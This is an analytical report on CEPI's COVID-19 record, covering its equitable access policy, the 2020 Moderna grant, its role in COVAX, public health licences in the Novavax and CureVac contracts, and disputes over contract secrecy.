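# CEPI's COVID-19 record: the Moderna grant, COVAX and access to vaccines in poorer countries

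## CEPI and its access policy before the pandemic

The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) is a non-profit organisation in Oslo that pays for the development of vaccines against epidemic diseases. Governments and charitable foundations fund it. It launched in January 2017, and three years later it made some of the first grants for a COVID-19 vaccine. It then helped to set up COVAX, the worldwide scheme that developed, bought and shared out COVID-19 vaccines from 2020 to 2023. CEPI led COVAX with Gavi, an alliance that finances and buys vaccines for lower-income countries, and the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations agency for health.

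CEPI has promised from the start that the vaccines it pays for will reach people in an outbreak whether or not they can afford them. Its first access policy set out detailed requirements for companies. The second, which was in force when COVID-19 appeared, left most of the details to negotiation.

### Vaccines without a paying market

CEPI grew out of the West African Ebola epidemic of 2013 to 2016. Researchers already had several candidate vaccines when the outbreak took hold in 2014, and one, rVSV-ZEBOV, proved highly effective in a trial in Guinea. Canada's public health agency had developed it, the biotechnology company NewLink Genetics had continued the work, and Merck had then acquired it and made the doses for testing. According to CEPI's *Preliminary Business Plan 2017-2021* (2016), efficacy trials of the Ebola vaccines could have started six months earlier if developers had finished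 the first human studies before the epidemic, or if regulators and researchers had agreed their procedures in advance.

Developers had little commercial reason to do that work beforehand. Outbreaks of these diseases are sporadic and mostly strike low-income countries, so a company cannot predict when it will sell a vaccine or how much. CEPI's planners estimated that a new medical product can take 10 to 15 years and cost over a billion dollars to bring to market, and that a vaccine project in animal testing has about a 30% chance of producing a licensed product. Before 2014 the US government had paid for most Ebola research, largely because it feared that terrorists might use the virus. During the epidemic some manufacturers spent heavily at their own risk, but nobody could count on them to do so again.

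Funders can fill such a gap in two ways. Push funding pays for research and manufacturing in advance, so the funder bears the loss if the vaccine fails. Pull funding is a promise to buy the product, so the funder pays nothing until there is something to buy. CEPI's founders designed it mainly as a push funder. It would take vaccine candidates from late animal studies through Phase II, the mid-sized human trials that come before large tests of effectiveness, and keep small stockpiles for use in an outbreak. It planned to bring four to six candidates that far within five years, at a cost of $600 million to $1 billion. Other organizations, such as Gavi and UNICEF, the UN children's agency, would continue to buy and deliver finished vaccines.

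A push funder such as CEPI has most influence over access before it signs the grant, while the developer still needs the money. Once a vaccine works, the buyers negotiate price, quantity and delivery dates. To have a say in these, CEPI had to write its terms into the first contract, often years before anyone knew whether there would be a vaccine.

### Founders, funders and governance

CEPI (2021) lists its five founders as the governments of Norway and India, the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation, the Wellcome Trust (a British charity that funds medical research) and the World Economic Forum. Norway, Japan, Germany, the Gates Foundation and Wellcome pledged about $460 million at the launch, and India contributed later. By December 2019 CEPI had committed up to $706 million to 19 vaccine candidates against five diseases (Lassa fever, MERS, Nipah, chikungunya and Rift Valley fever) and to three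 technologies for making vaccines quickly against "Disease X", WHO's name for a pathogen that nobody has yet identified.

CEPI's *Articles of Association* (2023) give the board 12 voting members. The funders elect four, three to represent governments or international organisations and one to represent non-profit funders. The board elects the other eight as independent individuals. A WHO representative may attend and speak but has no vote. The funders also meet in an Investors Council. CEPI's *Investors Council Terms of Reference* (2022) give each funder the same rights there, whatever the size of its contribution. The articles reserve no voting seat for civil society or for the countries where outbreaks are most likely, though people from either can sit as independent members.

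The Equitable Access Committee, a committee of CEPI's board, oversees the access promise. Its current role, under CEPI's *Equitable Access Committee Terms of Reference* (2026), is advisory. It guides the board and the chief executive on how to build access requirements into partnerships and how to manage CEPI's dependence on the organisations that buy and deliver vaccines. Unlike outsiders, its members can read CEPI's agreements with companies to check that staff are following the policy.

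Lawyers at Georgetown University's O'Neill Institute, who examined the COVID-19 agreements for CEPI (2022), credited CEPI's commitment to access partly to a "focused and efficient" relationship between the committee, the chief executive and the staff. They also recommended that CEPI consider adding a civil society member or another member from a low- or middle-income country. The committee normally has five members but had only three in June 2022, according to Devex's *CEPI external review recommends civil society and LMIC representatives*. CEPI's *CTHL Equitable Access Review* (2025), a study of its chikungunya programme, praised the committee's responsiveness but found that turnover had kept it from meeting regularly.

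### The policy of 2017 and its revision

CEPI's 2016 business plan included the principle that price should not be a barrier to access. Its planners also assumed that vaccines developed with CEPI's support would not be profitable, an assumption the pandemic later overturned. Under the plan, a developer whose vaccine turned out to have commercial value would either repay CEPI's investment or share the proceeds, for example through royalties.

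CEPI's board approved the first equitable access policy on 20 February 2017. Legal experts from WHO, Wellcome and Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), the medical humanitarian organisation, had helped to write it. Its requirements were specific:

- On price, vaccines had to be affordable to the people who needed them and sustainable for the manufacturer.
- On intellectual property, developers kept ownership of what they invented with CEPI's money, but CEPI held "step-in rights", which allowed it to license the invention for production elsewhere if the developer withdrew.
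- On data, developers had to register their trials in advance, publish the results within a year of finishing and make the articles free to read.

Large vaccine companies, including Johnson & Johnson, Pfizer and Takeda, objected, and some manufacturers told CEPI that they could not work with it on these terms. The technology behind an unprofitable Lassa vaccine may also be the basis of products that a company sells at a profit, so a right for CEPI to give the know-how to a competitor could put those products at risk too. CEPI needed these companies because few others could manufacture on a large scale. The board had in any case asked for a review of the policy after a year, and in December 2018 it adopted a much shorter text.

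CEPI described the change as a move from a "rules-based" to a "principles-based" approach. The new policy kept the same aim and a general commitment to open data and publications. It left the price to be set in each contract, along with the conditions on which CEPI could take a vaccine to another manufacturer, a right known in later contracts as a public health licence. Devex's *Battle over CEPI's access to vaccines policy deepens* reported that a clause on transparency had been removed.

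MSF had held a seat on the board during CEPI's first two years and had argued against the revision throughout 2018. On 5 March 2019, days before a board meeting in Tokyo, it published an open letter asking the board to reverse course. The Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *exchange of letters between MSF and CEPI* (2019) contains the letter and CEPI's reply. MSF mainly complained that the new policy no longer guaranteed an affordable price and gave the public and charitable funders no basis for holding CEPI to account over prices or intellectual property. CEPI had moved the working details into staff guidance that it kept secret. MSF had proposed that a panel of independent experts review the contracts for their effect on access, but the board had not taken up the idea.

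In the letter, MSF also accused the board of never making sure that the 2017 rules shaped the contracts CEPI was signing. If so, the rules had done little in practice even before the board dropped them.

CEPI replied that the old requirements had been "a barrier to many potential partners" and that it now secured access through legally binding agreements, which could include terms on price. It argued that this approach would cover all circumstances, whereas the old policy had covered only those it specified. The board stood by the revision at its meeting in Tokyo. The following week, Devex quoted Katy Athersuch, a policy adviser at MSF, complaining that a "two-pager" CEPI had published contained "zero detail". Health Policy Watch's *CEPI board reaffirms commitment to safeguard access to new vaccines* reported that the board had also promised to publish, by the end of the month, how the agreements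 already signed would achieve access. CEPI produced a summary later that March.

CEPI was right that a policy statement, unlike a signed contract, does not bind a company. A strict rule also does not help patients if the only firms able to make the vaccine refuse to sign. But a published minimum gives negotiators a position to fall back on and outsiders a standard to check agreements against. Without one, much depends on who needs the deal more. CEPI has since acknowledged that it negotiates terms case by case and that they reflect the "relative leverage" of the two sides. The O'Neill lawyers, who read 28 agreements with 17 partners for CEPI, found that it had won its best access terms from universities and from smaller and newer companies, as one would expect if bargaining strength decided the outcome. The finding does not show whether the 2017 rules would have secured better terms from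 the large companies, which might have gone elsewhere for money.

### Three tests of access

The dispute was about how to secure access, and CEPI's definition of access attracted less attention. CEPI's *You can't beat epidemics without equitable access to vaccines* defines the term for when an outbreak has begun. Suitable vaccines must be "first available to populations when and where they are needed" to stop the outbreak or contain an epidemic, "regardless of ability to pay". This wording contains three separate tests, which makes the definition more demanding than it looks.

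Under the access policy, vaccines have to be available when people need them, and those people have to get them first. A free dose does not meet this requirement if it arrives a year after other countries have vaccinated their populations.

**Medical need** means that doses should go where they will do most to stop the dis, not that every country should get an equal share. In a regional outbreak of Lassa fever or Nipah, the kind of event CEPI had in mind, it is usually clear which places qualify. In a pandemic, nearly every government can say that it has an outbreak to end, and the definition gives no way to rank their claims.

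Under the definition's "ability to pay" condition, a population's poverty should not keep it from getting the vaccine. The definition sets no maximum price, since a donor could pay a high one on a poor country's behalf. A low price is also not enough if the manufacturer has already sold its output to someone else. CEPI's *Annex A*, a set of contract terms that the vaccine maker Valneva disclosed in a securities filing, adds to the same definition that the price must be "sustainable to the manufacturer", which protects the company by putting a floor under the price.

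A vaccine can pass one of these tests and fail another, and CEPI did not control all three. The policy gives CEPI three lines of work: funding development and keeping experimental stockpiles that are free to use in an outbreak, working with others to get vaccines licensed, and working with others to buy, allocate and deliver them. CEPI largely controls only the first. For the rest, it relied on what its contracts obliged companies to do and on what its partners could afford to buy.

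The Equitable Access Committee met on 17 January 2020, less than a week before CEPI announced investments in three vaccines against the new coronavirus spreading in China. According to *Covax's Choices* (2020), by the American consumer-advocacy group Public Citizen, the members argued, as they had for some time, that affordability and transparency were critically important. They wanted CEPI to be clearer about how it implemented its existing policy "in a way that has teeth", rather than to write a new one. Ten months earlier, MSF had called the existing policy "toothless".

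## The January 2020 grant to Moderna

On the evening of 20 January 2020, three days after the Equitable Access Committee met, Moderna's chief executive, Stéphane Bancel, emailed CEPI to ask for about a million dollars. Moderna is an American biotechnology company that makes vaccines from messenger RNA (mRNA), a molecule that gives cells instructions for building a protein. No company had yet brought an mRNA product to market. According to CEPI's *Pandemic speed* (2025), Richard Hatchett, CEPI's chief executive, replied favourably seven minutes later.

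CEPI and Moderna announced the grant on 23 January. It paid for the first trial batches of what became one of the main COVID-19 vaccines in rich countries. The contract left most questions about access to a second agreement, which the two sides apparently never signed.

### From the sequence to the first injection

Chinese scientists published the new virus's genetic sequence on 11 January. Researchers can design an mRNA vaccine from a sequence alone, without growing the virus. Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which had worked together for several years, settled on a design within two days.

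Under the plan announced on 23 January, Moderna would manufacture the first batches of the vaccine with a CEPI grant of up to about $1 million. NIH, which had helped to design the vaccine, would carry out the studies that US regulators require before human testing and then run the Phase 1 trial, the small first study in people. CEPI did not design the vaccine or run the trial.

CEPI announced two other grants the same day, to the American company Inovio for a DNA vaccine and to the University of Queensland in Australia for a protein-based one. Health authorities had by then confirmed only 581 cases worldwide.

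Moderna finished its first batch on 7 February and sent it to NIH on 24 February. A volunteer in Seattle received the first injection on 16 March, 65 days after the sequence appeared.

### How much the money sped things up

The grant seems to have had a smaller effect than CEPI says. CEPI calls it "catalytic" and says that Moderna needed money fast to get the vaccine into trials. But Moderna and NIH had finished the design a week before Bancel wrote to CEPI. NIH was going to run the trial, and Moderna already had a plant in Norwood, Massachusetts, that could make the doses. The company had also ended 2019 with more than $1 billion in cash and investments, so it could have paid for the batches itself.

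Moderna had reason to want outside funding, because earlier outbreaks had ended before vaccine makers could finish a product, and in January 2020 nobody knew whether this one would do the same.

The grant probably saved Moderna days or a few weeks. If CEPI had refused and Moderna had been unwilling to spend its own money, the next large sponsor was the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), the US agency that pays for medical defences against epidemics and attacks. BARDA committed its first funds on 16 April, and waiting for them would have delayed the first batches by about 12 weeks. Moderna would probably not have waited that long while its competitors moved ahead. Even a few days could be worth far more than a million dollars in a pandemic, provided that delays in the later trials or in manufacturing did not cancel the gain.

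BARDA first committed up to $483 million to Moderna's vaccine, and by July 2020 it had raised the total to $955 million to take the vaccine through large trials to approval. CEPI's contribution was roughly 0.1 per cent of that total. In August the US government also ordered 100 million doses for about $1.5 billion.

### A short contract with a longer one to follow

CEPI split many of its COVID-19 vaccine agreements into two steps. Step 1 agreements released small sums quickly, before anyone knew which vaccines would work. If a candidate looked promising, a Step 2 agreement would provide much more money and fuller access terms, which typically included a public health licence, regular progress checks and procedures for settling disputes.

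In their review for CEPI, the O'Neill lawyers found some protections even in the Step 1 agreements, such as duties to share information promptly and to repay CEPI in specified circumstances. They dated Moderna's agreement to 23 January, the day of the announcement. Moderna warned investors that day that the final agreements were not yet in place and that it had not yet received any money.

CEPI has not published the contract. The best public description comes from the minutes of the Equitable Access Committee, which Public Citizen examined. CEPI's staff told the committee that the contract had a "short section on equitable access". This required Moderna to follow CEPI's access policy and to develop an access plan with CEPI within six months, as part of a more complete agreement. The contract also left licensing and step-in rights to that later agreement.

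If the duty to write a plan stood on its own, Moderna had to give CEPI one by late July 2020. If the duty depended on a second contract, Moderna had to do so only if it sought more funding. In December 2023, four campaign groups, including Public Citizen and MSF, described the duty as dependent on a second contract in their *Letter to CEPI*. They also stated that no further agreement on the COVID-19 vaccine had followed. The O'Neill review lists Moderna only among the Step 1 agreements.

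The two-step design worked as intended when a company still needed CEPI. Novavax, another American vaccine maker, signed a Step 1 agreement on 20 March 2020 and a much larger Step 2 agreement seven weeks later. By then Moderna had BARDA's money and did not need to return to CEPI. The design was therefore least reliable for the most promising vaccines, which were the most likely to attract a richer sponsor before CEPI could negotiate fuller terms.

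### Where Moderna's doses went

By late 2020, Moderna had announced sales to Israel, Canada, Switzerland, the United States and Qatar, but none to a poorer country. Canada had ordered 20 million doses, with an option to increase that to 56 million. The United States had ordered 100 million, with an option to increase that to 500 million.

That summer Moderna priced smaller orders at $64 to $74 for a two-dose course. Public Citizen pointed out that COVAX was planning on an average of about $21 a course for the countries that paid their own way. The US paid about $15 a dose under its August order, after funding much of the development. *The New York Times* reported in October 2021 that three middle-income countries, Botswana, Thailand and Colombia, were paying $27 to $30 a dose, nearly twice the US price.

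COVAX reached a supply agreement with Moderna in May 2021, almost nine months after the US order and days after WHO listed the vaccine for emergency use. The agreement covered up to 500 million doses, but only 34 million were due in 2021, all in the last three months of the year. Moderna later added 20 million doses for 2021. By the time most of the order was due, many people in rich countries had already received three doses.

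Comparisons with other manufacturers depend on which countries count as poor. According to the same *New York Times* report, about one million Moderna doses had reached low-income countries by October 2021, against 8.4 million from Pfizer and about 25 million from Johnson & Johnson, whose vaccine needed only one dose. Moderna later said that about a quarter of the 807 million doses it shipped in 2021 had gone to low- and middle-income countries, a much broader group. The O'Neill lawyers say that about two-thirds of two billion Oxford/AstraZeneca doses had gone to low- and lower-middle-income countries by November 2021, though India alone made and used a large part of these. An article in *The Lancet*, summarised in Salud y Fármacos' *La CEPI, la transparencia y la equidad en la respuesta a pandemias* (2026), concludes that Moderna sent a smaller share of its doses to low- and middle-income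 countries than any other COVID-19 vaccine supplier.

In October 2020, Moderna promised not to enforce its COVID-19 vaccine patents during the pandemic, a concession that its contract with CEPI apparently did not require. In March 2022, it made the promise permanent for the 92 countries supported by the Advance Market Commitment, COVAX's donor-funded arm, but asked manufacturers elsewhere to respect its patents again.

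The pledge removed a legal risk for other manufacturers but gave them none of the practical knowledge they needed to make the vaccine. According to the *Lancet* article, Moderna did not transfer its technology to manufacturers in low- and middle-income countries. In early 2022 the South African company Afrigen, with WHO's support, made a laboratory-scale copy of the vaccine from public information. This was far less than a factory would produce, and Moderna's help could have saved much of the work.

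### The dispute over leverage

Public Citizen argued in late 2020 that Moderna was violating CEPI's principle that access should depend on need rather than ability to pay. It cited the orders for Moderna's vaccine, the prices, and a July *Financial Times* report that the company intended to prioritize the US and other high-income countries.

There is strong evidence that ability to pay affected which countries got early doses, but weaker evidence that medical need was overlooked, because the US had one of the world's worst outbreaks in 2020 and could reasonably claim an early share. Switzerland and Qatar had a weaker claim than poorer countries with larger outbreaks.

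Public Citizen did not establish that Moderna had broken its contract. It had not obtained the agreement, and it acknowledged that it could not tell from public information exactly what Moderna was required to do. A company that promises to follow a policy with no fixed price, quantity or delivery date has much room to interpret it. CEPI also had no licence it could use if it disagreed with Moderna's interpretation.

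The people the O'Neill lawyers interviewed, all of them CEPI staff or members of its Equitable Access Committee, disagreed about whether CEPI could have obtained more. Some defended the two-step design, arguing that CEPI's mandate justified backing any promising candidate so that the world would have a vaccine at all. Others thought CEPI could have demanded modest concessions even before anyone knew the price or the volume. The lawyers did not settle the question, but advised CEPI to hold a meeting on it and to work out how to assess its leverage at Step 1.

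The grant's small size supports CEPI's defenders. Moderna could probably have managed without the money, and a long negotiation might have shut CEPI out of the project or delayed the first batches. But this defence is hard to reconcile with CEPI's claim that its money was catalytic. If Moderna needed the grant to start, CEPI had more bargaining power than its contract reflected.

Moderna would also have given up little by making a modest concession in January 2020, when it had no approved product and nobody knew whether the new vaccine would ever have a market. CEPI might have asked for a small share of future output at a price close to cost, or for a commitment to agree an access plan whether or not a second contract followed. Such terms seem attainable, though no public record shows that CEPI proposed them. They would have given CEPI a specific obligation to enforce, but they would not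 have given poorer countries first access to doses, since the US government had paid for the large trials and placed the biggest early order.

Time was the other constraint, but negotiating terms before an emergency may be a way around it. For the University of Queensland's grant, announced on the same day, CEPI's staff relied on a 2019 agreement that already included step-in rights, so CEPI could move quickly without giving them up.

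CEPI is still considering fast early contracts. The *CEPI Workshop Report* from a 2026 meeting on a tick-borne disease describes "Zero-Day Contracting", in which developers would accept standard terms with a click and leave the hard negotiations until a vaccine enters clinical trials. This would save time, but it could repeat the Moderna problem if the standard terms contain no access obligations that continue after another funder takes over. Participants did discuss building access provisions, or prices that rise with a country's income, into the development process.

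### CEPI's later deals with Moderna

CEPI and Moderna began a broader partnership on 30 October 2023. Pandemic PACT's *CEPI and Moderna harness mRNA technology to advance 100 Days Mission* records that the partnership's first project was to test antigen designs for several high-risk families of viruses before any human trials. An antigen is the part of a virus that a vaccine teaches the immune system to recognise. The partners did not say how much money was involved.

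The campaign groups wrote their letter a few weeks later. They noted that CEPI had kept the rights to its antigen designs, but they found little else about access in the announcement and could not tell who would own any resulting vaccine. Other CEPI announcements that year, including one with the University of Oxford, had promised technology transfer. The groups accepted that CEPI had rushed the 2020 agreement because of the emergency, and that the US government shared responsibility for what followed. The emergency was no excuse in 2023, and they asked CEPI to publish the terms on price, supply and licensing.

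In their next deal, in December 2025, CEPI agreed to invest up to $54.3 million in a Phase 3 trial, the large final stage of testing, of Moderna's vaccine against H5 influenza, a group of bird flu viruses that could cause a pandemic. According to CEPI and Moderna's *CEPI to Fund Pivotal Phase 3 Trial for Moderna's mRNA Pandemic Influenza* (2025), if regulators license the vaccine and a flu pandemic begins, Moderna will reserve 20% of its manufacturing capacity for the vaccine to supply low- and middle-income countries. It has promised them timely supply at affordable prices.

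This is much firmer than the 2020 clause, because it commits Moderna to a definite share before a pandemic starts. The share is still small for countries with more than four-fifths of the world's people, and the announcement does not define "timely" or "affordable". CEPI also had more bargaining power than in 2020, because the US government had cancelled up to $766 million in awards for Moderna's pandemic flu vaccines in May 2025 and the company needed another sponsor for the trial.

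Six months later CEPI again funded Moderna in an emergency. An outbreak of Bundibugyo virus, one of the viruses that cause Ebola disease, had spread through the Democratic Republic of the Congo and into Uganda. The existing Ebola vaccine, rVSV-ZEBOV, targets a related virus, and no Bundibugyo vaccine had reached human trials. On 1 June 2026 CEPI (2026) announced up to $50 million for Moderna, along with initial funding of up to $8.6 million for a vaccine from the University of Oxford and the Serum Institute of India, and up to $3.2 million for one from the non-profit developer IAVI. Moderna's award covers animal studies, Phase 1 trials and making doses for larger trials in advance, so that those trials can start as soon as the early results allow.

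CEPI called equitable access "core to these partnerships" and said that it and the developers were committed to rapid, affordable supply for the affected countries. It gave no price, quantity or licensing terms. Moderna's (2026) announcement contained no specific access commitment either. The *Lancet* article compares the award with the 2020 grant and criticises CEPI for committing the money without disclosing the access provisions. It recommends that CEPI tie its funding more explicitly to technology transfer and publish the main access terms of its agreements.

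The comparison with 2020 is imperfect, because the terms may be strong even though they are confidential, and few rich buyers would compete for a Bundibugyo vaccine. But $50 million should give CEPI considerably more influence than $1 million did, and outsiders cannot tell whether CEPI used that influence unless the terms are published.

The outbreak has since grown to more than 12,100 confirmed cases and nearly 6,000 deaths in the Congo, according to CEPI's *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC* (2026). On 30 November the Oxford vaccine entered a trial of whether the vaccines prevent disease. Moderna's doses were in the country by then, ready to join the trial. In *Guarantee Equitable Access to Bundibugyo Ebola Countermeasures and Publish a Transparent Roadmap*, The Independent Panel, which had reviewed the global response to COVID-19, called for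 a single public plan covering finance, responsibilities and access.

Gavi announced on 24 November that it has made an advance commitment to buy up to 1.5 million doses of the Oxford vaccine if the trial succeeds and regulators approve it, according to allAfrica's *Gavi Signs Agreement With Serum Institute of India to Secure Rapid Access* (2026). The agreement does not cover Moderna's vaccine.

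## CEPI's other vaccine investments and its role in COVAX

Moderna's grant was one of the smallest in CEPI's COVID-19 programme. By November 2020 CEPI had committed about $1.1 billion to nine vaccine candidates, nearly all of it after setting up COVAX with Gavi and WHO in April. The larger investments came with much stronger access terms than Moderna's. One of them supported the Oxford/AstraZeneca vaccine, which poorer countries received in large quantities. Most of the other vaccines failed or arrived after demand had begun to fall.

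### Who did what in COVAX

CEPI led COVAX's work on vaccine development and manufacturing. Gavi negotiated the purchases and ran the COVAX Facility, which pooled countries' demand and bought the doses. WHO set vaccination policy, drew up the principles for sharing doses between countries and assessed vaccines for emergency use. Each vaccine had to pass this assessment before COVAX could distribute it. UNICEF organised transport and supplied syringes and refrigerators.

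This division of labour predated the pandemic. Halabi, Gostin and colleagues (2023) explain in *The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) and the Partnerships* that Gavi supported CEPI's creation but regarded buying vaccines as its own core business. CEPI dealt with developers early, when they still needed money, and could write a right of first refusal into a contract, which required the developer to offer its doses to CEPI's partners before anyone else. Gavi or UNICEF would then buy the doses.

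COVAX was not a legal entity and could not sign contracts, so a company that made a promise to COVAX had in practice made it to CEPI or Gavi. Gavi signed the purchase agreements, and CEPI remained legally responsible for its agreements with developers. Public Citizen found this in the May 2020 minutes of CEPI's Equitable Access Committee, which also kept its oversight of the access terms.

An expert panel, the R&D and Manufacturing Investment Committee, recommended which vaccines to fund, and CEPI's board made the decisions. The Center for Global Development's *Lessons for R&D and Manufacturing Investment for Equitable COVID-19 and Pandemic Response* reviews the committee's choices and counts 14 candidates by late 2021.

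### The vaccines CEPI backed

The table shows six of CEPI's investments apart from Moderna, with the sums that Public Citizen had compiled by November 2020.

| Developer | CEPI funding | What became of the vaccine |
|---|---|---|
| Novavax (US) | $388 million | WHO listed it for emergency use in December 2021 |
| Oxford/AstraZeneca (UK) | $384 million | UK regulators authorised it in December 2020 and WHO listed it in February 2021 |
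| Clover (China) | $328 million | China authorised it for emergency use in December 2022 |
| Inovio (US) | $22.5 million | It never won approval |
| CureVac (Germany) | $15.3 million | CureVac withdrew it in October 2021 after a trial found only 48% efficacy |
| University of Queensland (Australia) | $4.5 million | The developers dropped it in December 2020 because it caused false positives on HIV tests |

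The first three developers account for about 96% of the money CEPI had committed by then. CEPI also gave $4.9 million to a project that Merck took over and about $0.6 million to the University of Hong Kong. It later added other developers, including Biological E in India and SK bioscience in South Korea.

CEPI's support for the Oxford vaccine began before the pandemic, when it paid for work on a MERS vaccine that used the same technology. In March 2020 it gave Oxford $1.1 million for animal studies and the first human trial. In June it committed $383 million to AstraZeneca, Oxford's commercial partner, mainly to transfer production to more factories. That deal secured 300 million doses for COVAX, at no profit to AstraZeneca during the pandemic, and gave CEPI the right to audit the company's cost calculations.

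By 16 November 2021 COVAX had delivered more than 175 million AstraZeneca doses to 130 countries, according to the O'Neill lawyers' review for CEPI. This was about 9% of the two billion AstraZeneca doses supplied worldwide by then, so most were supplied through other channels. Halabi and colleagues, who include members of the O'Neill team, call CEPI's role in global access to this vaccine its most visible success apart from its leadership in establishing COVAX. They attribute AstraZeneca's no-profit pledge largely to its university partners and their supporters. CEPI clearly helped make the vaccine cheap and widely available, but its contract was only one of the reasons.

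CEPI also funded supplies that several developers could use. It ordered 100 million glass vials, enough for two billion doses, and lent the American company Dynavax money to make an adjuvant, an ingredient that strengthens the immune response to a vaccine.

By CEPI's count in 2022, the developers it had funded had agreed to supply COVAX with about three billion doses if required. By mid-September that year COVAX had shipped 1.72 billion doses from all manufacturers. The difference between agreed and delivered doses was especially large for Novavax.

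### The Novavax doses that COVAX did not use

Gavi signed its purchase agreement with Novavax for 350 million doses on 6 May 2021, almost a year after CEPI's main contract with the company. Gavi (2021) expected the first doses in the third quarter of that year, once regulators had approved the vaccine.

The approvals came late. WHO listed the vaccine in December 2021, when CEPI welcomed it as "poised to play a central role" in COVAX. US regulators authorised it only in July 2022, after demand had started to dry up, BioPharma Dive reported. The US Food and Drug Administration gave it full approval in May 2025 (FDA, 2025).

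Novavax ended the agreement in November 2022 and blamed Gavi for failing to order the 350 million doses. By then Gavi had paid Novavax $700 million in advance, according to SABC News, half of it after the WHO listing. The two sides settled in February 2024. Novavax paid $75 million immediately and, as Gavi announced, agreed to pay up to $400 million more by the end of 2028. It can reduce that amount by supplying vaccines. Even if Gavi recovers the full $475 million, it will have lost $225 million of the advance.

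CEPI had chosen a vaccine that worked and negotiated good terms for it, but those terms could not ensure that the company would produce an approved vaccine on time or that COVAX would have a use for the doses a year later.

### The public health licence

CEPI's public health licences give it the right to take a vaccine to another manufacturer. Outsiders can read two of them because Novavax and CureVac filed redacted copies of their CEPI contracts with the US securities regulator.

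CEPI and Novavax's *Outbreak Response Funding Agreement (Step 2)* (2020) sets three conditions, and all of them must hold. CEPI must not be in serious breach of the contract itself. At least one regulator must have approved the vaccine, if only for emergency use. And one of these triggers must have occurred:

- Novavax declines additional work that CEPI requests.
- CEPI and Novavax agree that the company cannot carry out the agreed work.
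- Novavax seriously breaches the contract or its access plan and does not put this right within a set time.
- CEPI ends the contract because of default, insolvency, fraud or failure to perform.

Novavax would then have to hand over the project's results and materials, along with any help that another manufacturer reasonably needs. CEPI would pay reasonable costs, and Novavax could not sue over the use of the licence. CEPI would normally turn to a manufacturer that Novavax had already named. If CEPI and Novavax could not reach an agreement with that manufacturer in time, CEPI could choose another without Novavax's consent.

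The need for prior approval greatly weakened this licence. No regulator approved the vaccine until November 2021, so CEPI could not have used the licence for most of the year when doses were scarcest. CEPI had a separate right to demand technology transfer after ending the contract in certain circumstances. Slow production was also not a trigger unless it amounted to a breach.

CureVac's licence came from CEPI and CureVac's *Framework Partnering Agreement* (2019), which the two sides extended to COVID-19 in January 2020. In an outbreak, CEPI could use the licence if CureVac missed an agreed production timetable or did not make enough vaccine at an appropriate cost. CEPI could also use it if, after the project, the vaccine cost more to make than public agencies considered affordable. CureVac would then have to release its manufacturing information immediately and help the new producer.

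The licence covered any country with an outbreak or at risk of one, which in a pandemic means practically every country. CureVac also needed CEPI's consent before using technology from the project in a way that conflicted with CEPI's policies. Public Citizen argued that CEPI could use this clause to challenge sales that put rich countries first.

Even so, the licence had gaps. The contract did not define an "appropriate" quantity or cost, which could have led to a long dispute. CureVac depended on another company, Acuitas, for the fatty particles that carry mRNA into cells, and the contract included that technology only for a limited number of years.

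No public record shows that CEPI ever used a public health licence for a COVID-19 vaccine. CureVac's vaccine failed, so there was no reason to make it elsewhere. Novavax had already shared its technology with the Serum Institute of India, SK bioscience and Takeda in Japan, so a forced transfer might have added little. The licence may still have encouraged companies to keep their promises, though outsiders cannot measure this. CEPI (2024) says it has taken legal action when a partner threatened not to comply with access terms, but it does not name the partner or say whether a licence was involved.

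CEPI may also find such a licence hard to enforce quickly. The O'Neill Institute's *Equitable Access Review of CEPI's Chikungunya Partnership Agreements* (2025) covers four vaccine contracts, one of which appears to let the developer seek a court order against CEPI when CEPI uses the licence. The reviewers suggested that only CEPI should have that right. This change is sensible because the licence is meant for emergencies, and a few months in court could make it useless.

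### Two reviews of CEPI's bargaining power

The O'Neill lawyers had unusually good access for their COVID-19 review, which began in December 2021. They read the 28 agreements as well as board and committee papers, and held ten interviews with nine people, all from CEPI's staff or its Equitable Access Committee. CEPI paid for the review, and its staff arranged the interviews. Halabi and colleagues acknowledge that a fuller study would include CEPI's commercial and international partners. The review is therefore strong evidence of what the contracts contained, but much weaker evidence of how companies, Gavi or the receiving countries experienced them.

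Halabi and colleagues suggest that CEPI won its best terms from universities and smaller companies because firms such as Pfizer, Merck and Sanofi expected more from direct deals with rich governments, which attached fewer conditions. Even Novavax, one of the smaller companies, soon had more funding from the US government ($1.6 billion) than from CEPI ($388 million).

The lawyers also found that CEPI's contracts expressed its access policy in very different ways. Some repeated the promise of access regardless of ability to pay, while others assured the company that it would "suffer no financial loss" in any market. The committees that monitored each project sometimes had only two members, one from CEPI and one from the company. They mostly discussed operations, so compliance with even good contract terms could go largely unchecked.

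The Center for Global Development's reviewers examined the investment committee instead of the contracts. They credited it with backing a wide range of technologies and companies despite great uncertainty, and with setting up a team to deal with problems in technology transfer. But CEPI's money did not give CEPI enough insight into the companies or influence over them, and was too little to reserve doses before the large trials ended. COVAX was also slow to start its advance purchase agreements (contracts to buy doses before approval), so it had to compete with governments buying for themselves.

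The reviewers attributed much of this to funding. COVAX had $1.7 billion for development and manufacturing, or about 22 cents for each person in the world. Operation Warp Speed, the US vaccine programme, invested $12.4 billion, or about $38 for each American, which is roughly 170 times as much per person.

The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference. A trial costs the same however many people later use the vaccine, so research spending doesn't need to grow with population, although spending on factories does. Warp Speed's contracts also included orders for doses, whereas Gavi held COVAX's money for buying doses, which is not part of the $1.7 billion. Even in absolute terms, though, COVAX had far less to spend on a much larger task.

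COVAX made some decisions for reasons other than a shortage of money. It turned down some manufacturing offers because the price per dose, though lower than rich countries paid, was higher than the usual price of childhood vaccines. That was a poor standard in a pandemic, when a dose was worth far more if it came early.

### The dispute over secret contracts

Public Citizen could obtain only two of CEPI's COVID-19 contracts in 2020, those with Novavax and CureVac, and the published copies left out key figures. The Novavax copy, for example, omits the share of production that the company had to offer to COVAX.

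*Legal experts question 'wall of secrecy' around CEPI grants to vaccine developers* (Usher, 2020) reported in December 2020 that only one of ten developers with CEPI funding had committed doses to the poorest countries. Legal experts argued that secrecy made it hard to hold either CEPI or the companies to account. Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International, Public Citizen and MSF raised the matter with the boards of CEPI and Gavi. In a joint letter, Ganesan, Maybarduk and colleagues (2021) asked for every CEPI agreement on the nine vaccine candidates to be published.

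Public Citizen and three other groups renewed the demand in their December 2023 letter, pointing out that most of CEPI's money comes from public funders.

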